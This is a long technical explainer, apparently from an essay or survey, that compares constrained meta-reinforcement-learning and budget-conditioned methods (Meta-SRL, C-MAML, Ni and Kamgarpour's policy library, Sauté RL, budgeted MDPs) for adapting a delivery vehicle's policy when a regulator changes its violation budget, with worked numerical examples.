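M is the number of steps, α the learning rate, c the largest reward or cost in one time step, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and γ the discount factor. D is the distance from the starting policy to the best policy for the task, measured as the KL divergence between their action probabilities, averaged over the states that the best policy visits.

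As α grows, the first term falls and the second rises. At the best α the two are equal, and the bound is proportional to √(D/M). So if the starting policy is a quarter as far away, reaching the same bound takes a quarter of the steps.

The bound is useful for showing this pattern, but not for its absolute size. On a 4-by-4 grid with four actions, γ = 0.9, c = 1 and D = 1, it falls below 10, the largest possible total reward, only after about 20,000 steps. Khattar and colleagues gave their agents only eight steps on a grid of the same size.

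### How far does a new rule move the best policy?

In the earlier example, policy A earns 10 with six violations, B earns 7 with two, and C earns 3 with none. If choosing among them is a single decision each morning, D is the sum, over the three policies, of p·ln(p/q), where p is the probability of choosing that policy under the best plan for the new rule and q is its probability under the starting plan.

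If q is zero for a policy that the new rule requires, D is infinite. Khattar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the starting policy gives every action at least a small probability. In the table below, the operator starts from its old best plan, changed so that each unused policy has a 1 percent chance.

| Change | Old best plan | New best plan | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cut from 4 to 3 | A half the time, B half | A a quarter, B three quarters | 0.14 |
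| Budget cut from 4 to 1 | A half the time, B half | B half, C half | 1.96 |
| Penalty raised from 1 to 1.9 | B | B | 0.02 |
| Penalty raised from 1.9 to 2.1 | B | C | 4.61 |

The deeper budget cut is three times the size of the smaller one, but its D is about 14 times as large, so CRPO would need about 14 times as many steps for the same bound. The size of a penalty change hardly matters. A rise of 0.9 leaves B in place, while a rise of 0.2 that crosses the switching point at 2 moves the best plan further than any other change in the table.

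However, a large distance can come with a small loss. At a penalty of 2.1, policy B scores 2.8 and policy C scores 3, so an operator that kept B would lose only 0.2 a day. The bound greatly overestimates the loss near a switching point, where the two best policies are almost equally good.

KL divergence also ignores how similar two actions are. If the agent picks from a list of speeds, a policy that always drives at 30 miles per hour is equally far from a best policy that always drives at 29 and one that always drives at 15. The distance is smaller if the starting policy spreads its probability over neighbouring speeds.

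A starting policy that gives every action, including forbidden ones, a minimum probability cannot satisfy a flat prohibition (h = 0) on the first day if the vehicle ever gets an opportunity to violate that prohibition.

### What more experience adds

After T tasks, Khattar and colleagues average both kinds of regret over the tasks. Their main theorem bounds each average by a constant times

(1/√M) · √( 1/√T + E/T + D̂² )

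E is the total error from using learned policies and estimated visits in place of the true best policies and their visits. D̂² measures how different the tasks are. It is the smallest average distance that any single starting policy can have to the policies learned in all T tasks, and it is zero if every task leads to the same policy.

More tasks shrink the first term, but D̂² remains however many tasks the agent has seen. Say one city's budget keeps alternating between 3 and 4. The best plans are then the two mixtures of A and B from the table, and the best start lies midway between them, which gives a D̂² of about 0.034. In a second city the penalty alternates between 0.5 and 1, so the best plan switches between pure A and pure B. The best start is an even mixture, and D̂² is 0.693. With E at zero, the square root in the bound becomes:

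| Tasks so far, T | Budget alternates between 3 and 4 | Penalty alternates between 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| No limit | 0.18 | 0.83 |

The terms may have different constants, so only the pattern is meaningful. Sixteen tasks roughly halve the figure in the first city and cut it by a quarter in the second.

A city that revises a rule once a year would also take sixteen years to supply sixteen tasks, and by then the streets and the vehicle would have changed too. An operator that wants this benefit would have to include rules from other cities or invent plausible ones in a simulator, much as Meta-CPO does. In both of these cities, the operator would do better to store the two policies and reload the right one whenever an old rule returned. A single averaged starting point is more useful for rules that resemble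 earlier ones without repeating them.

If rules drift in one direction, an average over past tasks lags behind. Khattar and colleagues prove another bound that compares the learner with a sequence of changing starting policies. Leaving estimation error aside, the bound depends on the sum of the distances that the best starting policy moves between tasks or the sum of their squares, whichever is smaller. Ten moves of 0.1 add up to 1, but their squares add up to 0.1. For a single move of 1, both sums are 1. By this measure, phasing in a tighter budget makes learning easier than imposing the whole cut at once, provided that the best policy also moves gradually.

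Neither theorem guarantees compliance in each task. The average excess counts a cost below budget as negative, so a task under budget can offset one over budget. Ni and Kamgarpour group Meta-SRL with Meta-CPO in this respect. The regret also covers only the policy that CRPO returns, so it omits violations during the steps when CRPO was still reducing the cost, although a court would presumably count those too.

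### What the Meta-SRL experiments found

Khattar and colleagues tested Meta-SRL in four simulated environments. In Frozen Lake, falling into a hole incurs a cost. Acrobot, a two-link arm, has to swing its end up to a certain height and incurs a cost whenever either link swings in a prohibited direction. Half-Cheetah has to run at a target speed while keeping its head near a set height. Humanoid, a two-legged robot, has to walk in a given direction while keeping its arms near set angles.

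| Environment | Training tasks | What varied between tasks | Did the budget vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10 | Positions of the holes | No, it was always 0.3 |
| Acrobot | 50 | Mass and center of gravity of the links | Yes, separately for each link |
| Half-Cheetah | 100 | Target speed | No |
| Humanoid | 250 | Walking direction | No, it was always 4 |

For each environment they generated one set of similar tasks and one of less similar tasks. In Frozen Lake, the similar maps differed from the first by a single tile, while the others were random maps in which each tile had a 30 to 70 percent chance of being solid ice. In Half-Cheetah, target speeds ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 meters per second in the similar set and from 0 to 1 in the other. (For Humanoid they print the same range of directions for both sets, so those results say little about similarity.)

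Each agent then had very little time to learn a new task, with eight steps of five episodes each in Frozen Lake and five steps in Acrobot. The competing agents started from a random policy, from a policy learned on one other task, or from one of two plain averages of past policies.

On the less similar tasks, Meta-SRL reached high reward and low violations sooner than the others. The most interesting comparison is with the agent that started from one other task's policy, because an operator would normally continue from the old policy. That agent earned high rewards in Acrobot but did not satisfy both constraints, and in Half-Cheetah it was still over the limit after ten steps.

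On similar tasks this advantage largely disappeared. Starting from another task's policy worked about as well as Meta-SRL in Frozen Lake and Acrobot, and also did well in Half-Cheetah. This fits the theory, since a bound that improves with task similarity does so for any sensible way of reusing old policies. For an operator, then, a small rule change may not justify meta-learning.

Plain averaging was unreliable. One version did poorly even on similar tasks, and Khattar and colleagues suspect that the policies interfered with one another. Two networks can behave alike but have very different parameters, and averaging those parameters may produce a network that behaves like neither.

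Acrobot is the only one of the four environments in which the budget changed from task to task. Khattar and colleagues added random noise to each link's limit, with a variance of 0.1 for similar tasks and 0.3 for the others. But they varied the mass and the center of gravity in the same way, so the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from the budgets. The limits also varied around a default value, which is less demanding than a deliberate halving of the budget. The theorem's guarantee does not cover this experiment, because its constant grows with the number of states and Acrobot's states are continuous.

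### C-MAML

Constrained MAML (C-MAML) is closer in design to Meta-CPO and uses the same inner and outer loops (Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues, 2024, *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*). The inner updates enforce the task's budget and can be CPO steps or TRPO-Lagrangian steps, which combine a trust region with a multiplier.

The main difference from Meta-CPO is in the outer loop. Cho and Sun differentiate through the constrained updates, while Daaboul and colleagues use a first-order approximation, which takes less computation but ignores how much of each update must go toward reducing violations.

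To compensate, they require the starting policy's expected cost to stay within the budget before any adaptation, and the outer loop enforces this with a separate multiplier. In the two-parameter vehicle example, the shortcut alone left the starting speed unchanged. The added constraint lowers that speed if the starting policy speeds too often, but the size of the correction depends on the number of violations, not on how the inner step responds.

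A safety critic, a network that predicts future cost from each state, estimates the starting policy's cost. C-MAML trains this critic across all tasks and copies it into each new one, but it starts the network that predicts reward from random parameters every time. Reusing the critic would suit a change in a legal quota, because the critic predicts the number of violations, which for a given policy in a given city does not depend on how many the law permits. If the law added a new prohibition, the predictions would leave out violations of it.

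Daaboul and colleagues first define a separate cost function and budget for each task, but their working algorithm uses one cost and one budget for all tasks, so the quota never changes. They explain that conflicting constraints make it hard to find a starting point that is safe for every task, and that many robots share the same constraints anyway, such as not twisting a joint too far. This simplification removes the problem that a delivery company with different quotas in different cities needs to solve. Both outer constraints are also averages over tasks, so they have the same weakness as Meta-CPO's.

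In the experiments, a simple robot had to reach a goal past ten hazards and ten vases. Daaboul and colleagues generated 106 layouts and compared four starting policies, fine-tuning each with TRPO-Lagrangian for about ten iterations under a budget of 5:

- C-MAML learned faster than a random policy and kept costs near the budget.
- A policy that TRPO-Lagrangian had already trained adapted faster than C-MAML, but with higher costs.
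- Ordinary MAML, which ignores costs in its inner updates, also adapted faster at a higher cost.

Cho and Sun did not make the comparison with the already trained policy. It suggests that continuing from an existing policy can be the quickest way to regain reward, and that the benefit of constrained meta-learning is fewer violations during adaptation. In an easier set of 107 layouts with one vase each, C-MAML also adapted faster than the trained policy.

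Daaboul and colleagues also tested the method without the constraint on the starting policy. Costs then fluctuated more during meta-training, and the adapted policies stayed within the budget of 5 less consistently, although both versions sometimes exceeded it. This is evidence that the constraint helps repair the first-order shortcut, but it doesn't show that the repaired shortcut matches the full derivative, because they did not compare C-MAML with Meta-CPO.

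They also ran C-MAML with CPO in the inner loop and a budget of 10, and it again stayed within the limit. Each budget had its own experiment and training, so the agent never switched from one budget to the other. Fine-tuning appears to have used the same 106 layouts as meta-training, which would make these tests easier than Cho and Sun's tests on new ranges of layouts.

### Predicting the next rule

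Meta-SRL's starting policy summarises the past, but sometimes the current rule helps predict the next one. In the earlier example of a city where the penalty is either 0.5 or 1, suppose that the penalty switches 90 percent of the time and otherwise stays the same. The best single start is still an even mixture of A and B, at an average distance of 0.69. But if the current penalty is 1, the operator can expect 0.5 next and start with A 90 percent of the time, which reduces the average distance to 0.33.

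Yuan, Xu and Zhu (2025) build on this idea in *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*. They assume that tasks follow a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each next task depends only on the current one. Choosing a starting point then becomes a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the state is the current task and the action is the set of initial parameters for the next task. They solve it with an off-policy algorithm, which can reuse old experience. This helps because each change of task provides only one new example. A separate mask makes unsafe actions very unlikely while the agent operates.

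The test environments were Frozen Lake, Acrobot, Half-Cheetah and Hopper, a one-legged robot. The abstract does not specify whether the budget varied between tasks and gives no figures for the results.

Laws probably change too rarely for this to work on real legal history. A chain with three levels of fine has six transition probabilities to estimate, and twenty years of annual changes would provide only twenty observations. The pattern may also change. A chain fitted to San Francisco's yearly increases in parking fines would not have predicted the cuts of 2026, though the city announced those in advance, so there was no need to predict them. The method seems better suited to limits that change often and follow a pattern, such as speed limits that depend on traffic or the time of day.

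The more recent *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a new budget at random for each deployment. In two of its simulated running tasks, the speed limit also differs from task to task, and the agent is not told what it is. The agents adapt mainly by using a record of recent episodes as input. The budgets come from the same range as in training, so even this design does not test a cut to a budget lower than any the agent has met before.

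## Can the new limit be kept while the policy is still adapting?

Once a lower budget takes effect, it applies even while the agent is still learning to meet it. In the two-parameter example, a vehicle that commits 9 violations a day when the budget falls to 5 needs at least four CPO recovery steps. If it makes one decision per second, it collects 28,800 steps of experience in an eight-hour shift, about what Ray and colleagues collected for one update, so each recovery step takes about a day. Over those four days the vehicle commits 10 more violations than the law allows, and complying on the fifth day does not undo them.

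An agent can keep to the new limit while adapting if it starts from a policy that already meets it. Xu and Zhu improve such a policy in steps that each stay within the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour mix the starting policy with one that earns more reward, and increase the second policy's share as the agent gathers evidence.

### Every policy within the budget

Ni and Kamgarpour define exploration as safe if every policy the agent runs in the new task has an expected cost within the budget. This is stricter than Meta-SRL's guarantee, which covers only an average over tasks.

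Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, measure the difference with a total that ignores unused budget:

total excess = the sum over days of max(0, J_C(that day's policy) − h)

The vehicle in the earlier example, whose penalty moved up and down around 0.75, ran policy A (six violations) and policy B (two violations) on alternate days under a budget of 4. Its violations average exactly 4, but every day with A adds 2 to the total excess, which reaches 30 after a month. If the operator instead chose between A and B by tossing a coin each morning, the total excess would be zero, because each day's policy would be an even mixture with an expected cost of 4. Safe exploration therefore prevents an operator from offsetting a bad policy today with a good one tomorrow, but it does not cap the number of violations that actually occur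 on a given day.

### A formula for the adapted policy

Meta-CPO finds each step with a general solver. Xu and Zhu designed their step so that the solution has an explicit formula. With one cost, it is

new probability of action a ∝ old probability × exp( [A_R(a) − u·A_C(a)] / η )

in each state. A_R and A_C are the action's reward and cost advantages under the old policy. The multiplier u makes costly actions less likely when the budget requires it, and a larger η makes the step smaller.

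Suppose the delivery vehicle chooses among A, B and C each morning, the new budget is 1, and η is fixed at 5. The starting policy mostly uses C, so it complies.

| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0.70 | 4.15 |
| One step with u = 0 | 14.5% | 31.8% | 53.7% | 1.51 | 5.29 |
| One step with u = 0.74 | 7.2% | 28.4% | 64.4% | 1.00 | 4.64 |

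The step with u = 0 earns more but breaks the limit. At u = 0.74 the vehicle uses exactly its budget and still earns more than before. Further steps would replace A with B until the vehicle reached the best policy for this budget, half B and half C, with a reward of 5.

The example has only one decision a day, so the formula predicts the new cost exactly. Over a long shift, changing a decision also changes the situations that follow, so the prediction is less accurate. Xu and Zhu therefore let η grow with u, which makes the steps smaller when the budget is binding.

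The guarantee that a step keeps the policy within the budget without lowering its reward requires a compliant starting policy. If the first policy complies, each adapted policy does too, so the guarantee also covers the next step. But if an operator was using its whole budget of 4 and the regulator cuts the budget to 1, the operator can't start from the old policy because it exceeds the new budget.

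### Training the starting policy

Xu and Zhu train the meta-policy to give high reward after one adaptation step, while requiring the meta-policy itself to meet every task's budget. Ni and Kamgarpour explain that, even with many tasks, each training update needs to use only the task whose limit the current policy exceeds the most.

The formula also reduces the computation needed for training. Methods like MAML need second derivatives, and the full matrix of these, the Hessian, would have 4 million entries for a network of 2,000 parameters. Xu and Zhu's training avoids the Hessian because the formula expresses the adapted policy directly in terms of the meta-policy. Only the multipliers, one for each constraint, remain to be solved for.

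Their main theorem lets engineers choose between strict compliance and higher reward. The tradeoff depends on a margin m, which is proportional to a measure of the task distribution and to 1/(1 − γ)². If engineers require the meta-policy to meet every budget exactly, the adapted policies never exceed their budgets, but their reward is compared only with that of the best policy for a budget of h − m. If engineers let the meta-policy exceed each budget by m, the comparison is with the best policy for the full budget h, but the adapted policies may exceed that budget by up to m. In both cases, the guaranteed reward is the comparison policy's reward minus a term that depends on how much the tasks vary. In the three-policy example with h = 1 and m = 0.3, the strict choice lowers the comparison policy's reward from 5 to 4.4.

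If the limit is a law, an operator would have to choose the strict version. But the margin m may be too large to be informative. At γ = 0.99, it includes a factor of about 40,000, so m is small only if the other factors are tiny.

Ni and Kamgarpour point out that these guarantees also assume that the agent knows the new task. In practice, the agent has to estimate the advantages from experience, and an error in A_C could put the adapted policy over the limit. The assumption is easier to accept when only the budget changes. The new budget changes only u, and the streets stay the same, so the operator can estimate the advantages for the starting policy before the law takes effect.

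### What Xu and Zhu's tests found

Xu and Zhu tested their method in six simulated environments. Robots learn to move in Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper, and have to avoid collisions in Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle. They compared it with Meta-CPO, MAML with a penalty for violations, and Meta-CRPO, named after the CRPO algorithm used in Meta-SRL.

Xu and Zhu tracked the highest cost in any test task over about 15 adaptation steps for Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle. They report strict compliance with the limits.

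The savings of up to 70 percent in training and 50 percent in testing are in computing time, with training time measured per iteration. They do not reduce the number of shifts a vehicle must drive under the new law to collect data.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested Xu and Zhu's method against their own in a small gridworld. Xu and Zhu's method stayed within the limit throughout but learned more slowly.

### A library and a safe policy

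Ni and Kamgarpour build a library of policies in the simulator rather than training one starting point for adaptation. They sample many tasks and select a smaller set such that almost every task is close to one in the set. They then find a nearly optimal policy for each selected task, and a single safe policy that meets the constraint in all of them with some margin ξ. The library also records the reward and cost to expect from each policy if its own task is the real one.

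In the real task, the agent runs a mixture. At the start of each episode it picks the candidate, the library policy with the highest predicted reward, with probability α. Otherwise it picks the safe policy. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set α to zero, so that the agent runs only the safe policy.
2. Compare average reward and cost so far with the library's predictions for this mixture.
3. If they differ by more than chance can explain, discard the candidate, take the next best one and return to the first step.
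4. If they agree and there is enough data, raise α and start a new comparison.

A candidate policy can be dropped for doing either better or worse than predicted, because both results suggest that it was trained for a different task from the real one.

Policies B and C under a budget of 1 show why α has to start low. C never speeds. B in fact commits 2 violations a day, but the operator does not know this yet, and suppose that up to 10 a day are possible. To stay within the budget even in the worst case, the operator can run B on only one day in ten. As data on B accumulate, the worst case improves and the permitted share rises:

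| Most violations B could have, given the data | Largest safe α | Expected reward | True expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The weight stops at 0.5 because B alone would break the limit. In the full algorithm, the library entry for a budget of 1 would be the even mixture of B and C. That mixture stays within the limit by itself, so its weight could rise almost to 1.

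The vehicle learns slowly early on because, at α = 0.1, it runs B about three times in a month, and only those shifts provide information about B.

### How much experience the guarantee needs

With high probability, every policy that the algorithm runs is within the limit, and its final policy is close to the best one. Up to logarithmic factors, the amount of experience it needs from the new task is proportional to

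N / ( ξ² ε² (1 − γ)⁵ )

where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward and N is the covering number, the smallest number of tasks that have almost all others close to them. The best comparable method without a training phase needs an amount proportional to |S|²|A| / (ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶), according to Ni and Kamgarpour, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid with 49 cells and four actions at γ = 0.9, prior training replaces a factor of about 96,000 with N. If N is 10, that is an enormous saving, though the formulas leave out constants. If tasks vary in many ways at once, N can be so large that training offers little benefit.

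Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound. For some distributions of tasks, no algorithm can reliably find a good policy that meets the constraint with substantially less experience. The tasks in these hard cases have different transition probabilities, so the agent has to work out which task it faces.

The bound does not show how cautious the algorithm is. Suppose γ = 0.9, the safe policy has a margin of 1 on a scale where the most extreme possible total is 10, and errors from training are negligible. For about 95 percent confidence in a run of two million episodes, the agent following the published rule waits about 73,000 episodes before it first raises α, and then raises it only to 0.048. Each later increase multiplies the odds of running the candidate by 1.5. If the candidate uses its whole budget, α passes one half after about 1.1 million episodes.

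With one shift per episode, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would need 73 days to reach the first increase and about three years to reach one half. These are worst-case figures, and a margin five times larger shortens the first wait to about 2,900 episodes. An operator might still prefer a weaker guarantee. The safe policy complies from the first day, so waiting costs the operator income but doesn't cause violations.

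### The gridworld test

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm in a 7-by-7 grid where an agent has to reach a goal without spending much time in red cells. Each red cell has a cost of 10, and the limit on total discounted cost is 1.5. The agent's moves sometimes go wrong, and the tasks differ in how often this happens. The best policy takes a shortcut between the red cells when errors are rare and a longer route along the edge when they are common.

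They computed the safe policy for the highest error rate, which guarantees that it also complies at every lower rate. They then drew ten test tasks and compared their algorithm with Xu and Zhu's method and two methods that have no training phase. All four started from the same safe policy and stayed within the limit. The new algorithm had about 50 percent less regret in reward than the best of the others.

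This supports the theory under favorable conditions. The grid is small enough for a computer to find optimal policies exactly, and tasks differ only in their error rates, most of which are similar. "Safe" also means that the average total over episodes stays within the limit of 1.5. With discounting, entering a red cell after ten steps adds about 3.5 to an episode's total, so an agent could do so in more than 40 percent of episodes and still meet the limit.

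The limit was 1.5 in every task, so the test does not show what happens when a budget changes. The paper's theory does cover that case.

### When only the budget changes

Ni and Kamgarpour write the constraint without a budget: the expected discounted total of a number c, recorded at every step, must be at least zero. An ordinary budget fits this form if the agent receives a small allowance at each step and pays its costs out of it:

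c(s, a) = (1 − γ)h − C(s, a)

The discounted allowances add up to h, so the discounted total of c is h − J_C. This total is at least zero exactly when the policy is within its budget. If the regulator changes the budget by Δh, c shifts by (1 − γ)Δh at every step, while rewards, streets and traffic stay the same.

The distance between two tasks is defined as the largest difference in any component, so changing the budget by Δh moves the task by (1 − γ)|Δh|. At γ = 0.99, cutting a budget from 4 to 1 moves the task by 0.03. For an undiscounted shift of H steps, the allowance per step is h/H, so the same cut moves the task by 3/H.

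Tasks that differ only in their budget therefore vary along one dimension, so a small library of policies can cover them. Budgets from 1 to 5 need five policies, one for each whole number. If traffic also varied and needed five levels, the library would need 25 policies, and with four such quantities it would need 625.

The operator can also cover budgets that fall between these by mixing policies. For a budget of 3.6, it could use the policy for 3 on 40 percent of days and the policy for 4 on the rest. In the three-policy example, this earns 8.2, the highest reward possible at that budget. Mixing A, B and C alone is enough for every budget from 0 to 6.

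The theorem itself requires a much finer library, about 300 policies for budgets between 1 and 5 at γ = 0.9 and with a margin of 1. Its conditions have to allow for differences in traffic or steering, whose effects build up over an episode. A budget difference doesn't build up, because it changes any given policy's unused budget by exactly Δh, so a policy trained for a budget of 3 complies with every budget above 3 without further checks.

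The lower bound also matters less when the law is public. Its hard cases require the agent to find out which task it faces, but the operator can read the new budget in the regulation and select the matching library entry. With a perfect simulator, the agent would then have nothing left to learn. Raising α gradually still protects against an imperfect one. If real traffic causes 20 percent more violations than simulated traffic, an even mixture of B and C commits 1.2 a day under a budget of 1, while a vehicle that starts at α = 0.1 commits 0.24 and can measure the error while still under budget. The formal guarantee covers such an error only if the training tasks included similar errors, which adds a second dimension to the library.

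### The strictest law anticipated

The safe policy must stay below the lowest budget in the family by at least the margin ξ. If an operator expects budgets as low as 1 and wants a margin of 0.5, its safe policy may commit at most 0.5 violations a day on average. Running B one day in four and C otherwise meets this limit and earns 4 a day. Running C every day earns only 3 but doubles the margin, which cuts the amount of experience in the bound to a quarter or less. The operator doesn't need the safe policy until the law changes, so it can keep earning more under the old budget before then.

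Costs are never negative, so the margin can't be larger than the lowest budget. If that budget falls from 1 to 0.1, the largest possible margin also falls to a tenth, and the bound rises at least a hundredfold. Under a flat prohibition (h = 0), there is no margin and the theorem does not apply. C still complies with the prohibition, but any mixture that includes B violates it.

The operator has no guarantee if the new law is stricter than any the engineers anticipated, and may have none if the law creates a new kind of offence. For example, Policy C never speeds, but it may well use the street outside the school. If driving there became an offence, nobody would have checked the policy's cost for it, because the offence did not exist in training.

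### Without a policy known to be safe

Some operators will have several working controllers but no proof that any of them complies. Pandit and colleagues consider a supervisor that picks one controller from a fixed set before each episode, based on conditions such as the weather forecast. It gradually learns what reward and cost to expect from each controller under each set of conditions.

Their algorithm chooses each episode's penalty from its current estimates alone. The penalty is zero if the estimated cost is within the budget. Otherwise, it is just high enough to bring the estimate down to the budget. If no single penalty achieves this, the algorithm mixes two choices, as the vehicle did with A and B. Ordinary multiplier methods also use a record of past excess, so a month under budget can offset a month over it.

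The algorithm that Pandit and colleagues analyze needs no safe starting controller, but it can break the limit while its estimates are poor. They prove that its total excess over the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. A hundred times as many episodes would then allow about ten times the total excess, or about a tenth as much per episode. In simulations of a quadrotor drone and a building's controls, its total excess was 6 to 9 times lower than with two kinds of multiplier method, and its loss in performance was lower or comparable.

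Their method should suit a budget change particularly well, although the theorem assumes a constant budget. The estimates describe what each controller does, so they do not depend on the law. An algorithm that has already learned the costs of A, B and C could switch from a budget of 4 to a budget of 1 on the first morning by recalculating one number. A much tighter budget might require a higher cap on the penalty, because the cap depends on how far below the budget at least one policy can stay.

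### When the agent is unsure of the rule

The methods so far limit an average, whereas Li and colleagues want the agent to avoid unsafe states altogether while it is still working out which task it faces. They calculate safety from the information state, which combines the agent's physical state with its belief, the probability it assigns to each possible task.

Suppose a vehicle enters an unfamiliar street and assigns a 90 percent probability to a speed limit of 30 miles per hour and a 10 percent probability to a limit of 20. Driving at 25 has a 90 percent chance of being legal, while driving at 18 has a 100 percent chance. Once the vehicle passes a sign confirming the limit of 30, driving at 25 is also certain to be legal, although the vehicle and the street have not changed.

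Li and colleagues define the safety value of an action as the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state after taking it. This value is zero if the current state is unsafe, and otherwise it is the average safety value of the information states that may follow. An algorithm can learn the value from this recursive rule, but learning is not guaranteed to settle on a single answer. They therefore use a version of the rule in which the episode ends at random, with a small fixed probability at each step, and prove that this version has only one solution.

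The random ending also helps to rank imperfect policies. Without it, any policy with a constant risk of violation at every step would eventually commit a violation, so its probability of staying safe forever would be zero however small the risk. If the episode has a 1 percent chance of ending at each step, a policy with a 1 percent risk of violation per step has a safety value of about 0.50, and a policy with a 0.1 percent risk has a value of about 0.91.

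Their algorithm trains one network to earn reward and another to stay safe. If the reward network proposes an action whose safety value is too low, a filter replaces it with the safety network's action. A further network summarises recent experience as an approximate belief. In a new task only this belief changes, so the networks need no retraining. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes adaptation without parameter updates, and reports that its agents meet their limits even in tasks that differ substantially from those in training.

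Li and colleagues compared their algorithm with PEARL, a standard meta-learning method that also infers the task from experience, and with a version of PEARL that adds a multiplier for costs. In both Half-Cheetah tasks, PEARL earned high rewards but often broke the speed limit. Adding the multiplier reduced violations, but only the new algorithm kept them near zero, and it still earned competitive rewards. When the target speed was below the limit, it did about as well as PEARL. When the target was above the limit, it earned less reward because it stayed within the limit. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

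The proofs assume exact beliefs and exact safety values, but the experiments approximate both with neural networks, so the proofs don't guarantee the low violation counts seen in the experiments. A safety value also counts every violation as a failure, which corresponds to h = 0, so it can't represent a cut from four allowed violations a day to one.

This approach fits a lowered speed limit better. The theory lets the constraint differ from task to task, so engineers could train an agent on many speed limits and let it infer the current one, although Li and colleagues kept the limit the same within each benchmark. Their agent also receives the value of the constraint at every step, which shows how close it is to the limit. A vehicle with a reliable map or camera can get a similar signal for posted speed limits, but for many other offences the first signal would be a ticket.

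## Can a policy be told the new limit instead of relearning?

When a regulator publishes a new quota, the operator knows the number before it takes effect. Meta-learning is designed for a harder problem, in which the agent has to learn from experience what its new task requires. If only the budget changes, engineers can train a budget-conditioned policy, which takes the budget as an input alongside the vehicle's position and speed, on many different budgets. When the law changes, the operator enters the new number. The policy's parameters stay the same, and the vehicle needs no recovery steps or new experience.

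### A budget that runs down during the day

The simplest input is the remaining budget b. It starts at the day's limit and falls with each violation:

b′ = b − cost

Suppose the delivery vehicle makes three deliveries in a shift. Each customer pays a bonus for an early delivery, either $1 or $4 with equal probability, and the vehicle learns the amount just before it sets off for that delivery. Earning a bonus always requires one speeding violation. The permit limits violations in every shift, not just on average.

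The best policy follows from working backward. Before the last delivery, an unused violation is worth $2.50 on average. So if the vehicle has two deliveries and one violation left, it should pass up a $1 bonus and wait. If the bonuses turn out to be $4, $1 and $4, the same policy behaves as follows under two limits:

| Delivery | Bonus | Limit of 1 | Limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4 | b = 1, speeds | b = 2, speeds |
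| Second | $1 | b = 0, does not speed | b = 1, does not speed |
| Third | $4 | b = 0, does not speed | b = 1, speeds |
| Total bonuses | | $4 | $8 |

On the third delivery, only b differs between the two columns. If the regulator cut the limit from 2 to 1 mid-shift, after the first delivery, b would drop from 1 to 0 and the vehicle would stop speeding at once.

A limit on every shift reduces earnings more than a limit on the average across shifts. Before the bonuses are known, this policy's expected earnings are $3.63 per shift under a limit of 1 violation. If violations only had to average 1 per shift, the vehicle could speed for two thirds of the $4 bonuses and earn $4 per shift on average.

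Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues trained agents this way in *Sauté RL* (2022). Their method adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the ordinary reward with a large fixed penalty once the budget falls below zero. Because this changes the simulator and not the learning algorithm, engineers can use it with almost any algorithm.

In one test, researchers trained policies with a budget of 60 and ran them with budgets of 40 and 80. The policies did about as well as others trained for those budgets, but some runs went over the limit. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the limits more reliably. Without its remaining budget as an input, an agent balancing a double pendulum left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. The method does not prevent violations during training, so training should be done in a simulator.

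The remaining budget can also rule out actions in advance. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns from logged data and removes every action whose predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget. In some states, this leaves no actions, as when a vehicle with no remaining budget (b = 0) is on a road where it cannot avoid a violation. The predictions must therefore cover a long enough horizon to keep the vehicle off that road.

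### Budgets that hold on average

Subtracting each violation from b works when the limit applies to every shift, but the budget h in a constrained Markov decision process limits only the expected cost. Boutilier and Lu introduced the budgeted Markov decision process for this case in 2016. Their algorithm needed a finite number of states and known probabilities. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to continuous states and to agents that learn from experience.

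Their policy takes the current budget as an input. With each action it chooses a budget for everything that follows, and the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each action, can't exceed the current budget. In the earlier coin toss between A and B under a budget of 4, A would get a budget of 6 and B a budget of 2. If the regulator cuts the budget to 3, the probability of A becomes (3 − 2)/(6 − 2), or a quarter. The algorithm does this calculation in every state, using its predictions of the reward and cost of each action.

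Carrara and colleagues tested the method on two simulated applications. The first was a telephone booking system that could ask callers to speak, which risked mishearing them, or to use the keypad, which risked making them hang up. Each hang-up counted as a cost. The second was a car on a two-lane road with slow vehicles ahead and oncoming traffic in the other lane. The cost was the share of time the car spent in the wrong lane.

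In both applications, one budget-conditioned model did almost as well as ten policies trained with different fixed penalties. The booking system met every budget, but the car spent about 10 percent of its time in the wrong lane when its budget was zero. Carrara and colleagues suggest that approximation errors led the model to underestimate future costs. The driving simulation is the closest of these to a traffic law, and its result is a reason not to rely on a learned budget input to enforce an absolute prohibition.

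The training data also have to include careful behavior. In a maze with a risky corridor and a safe one, an agent that explored only for reward collected nearly all its data in the risky corridor, so its policy did badly at low budgets. Drawing the starting budget at random from the whole range solved this. An operator that trained only on driving logs from a lenient city could have the same problem if the city became stricter.

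### Limits between and beyond those in training

Constraint-conditioned policy optimization (CCPO) aims to work at limits for which the agent has collected no experience. Yao, Liu and colleagues introduced this two-part method in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

The first part estimates values. A few policies, each with its own budget, collect experience. From this the algorithm learns to predict the total reward and total cost that follow an action a in state s under any budget h:

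Q(s, a | h) = ψ(s, a) · z(h)

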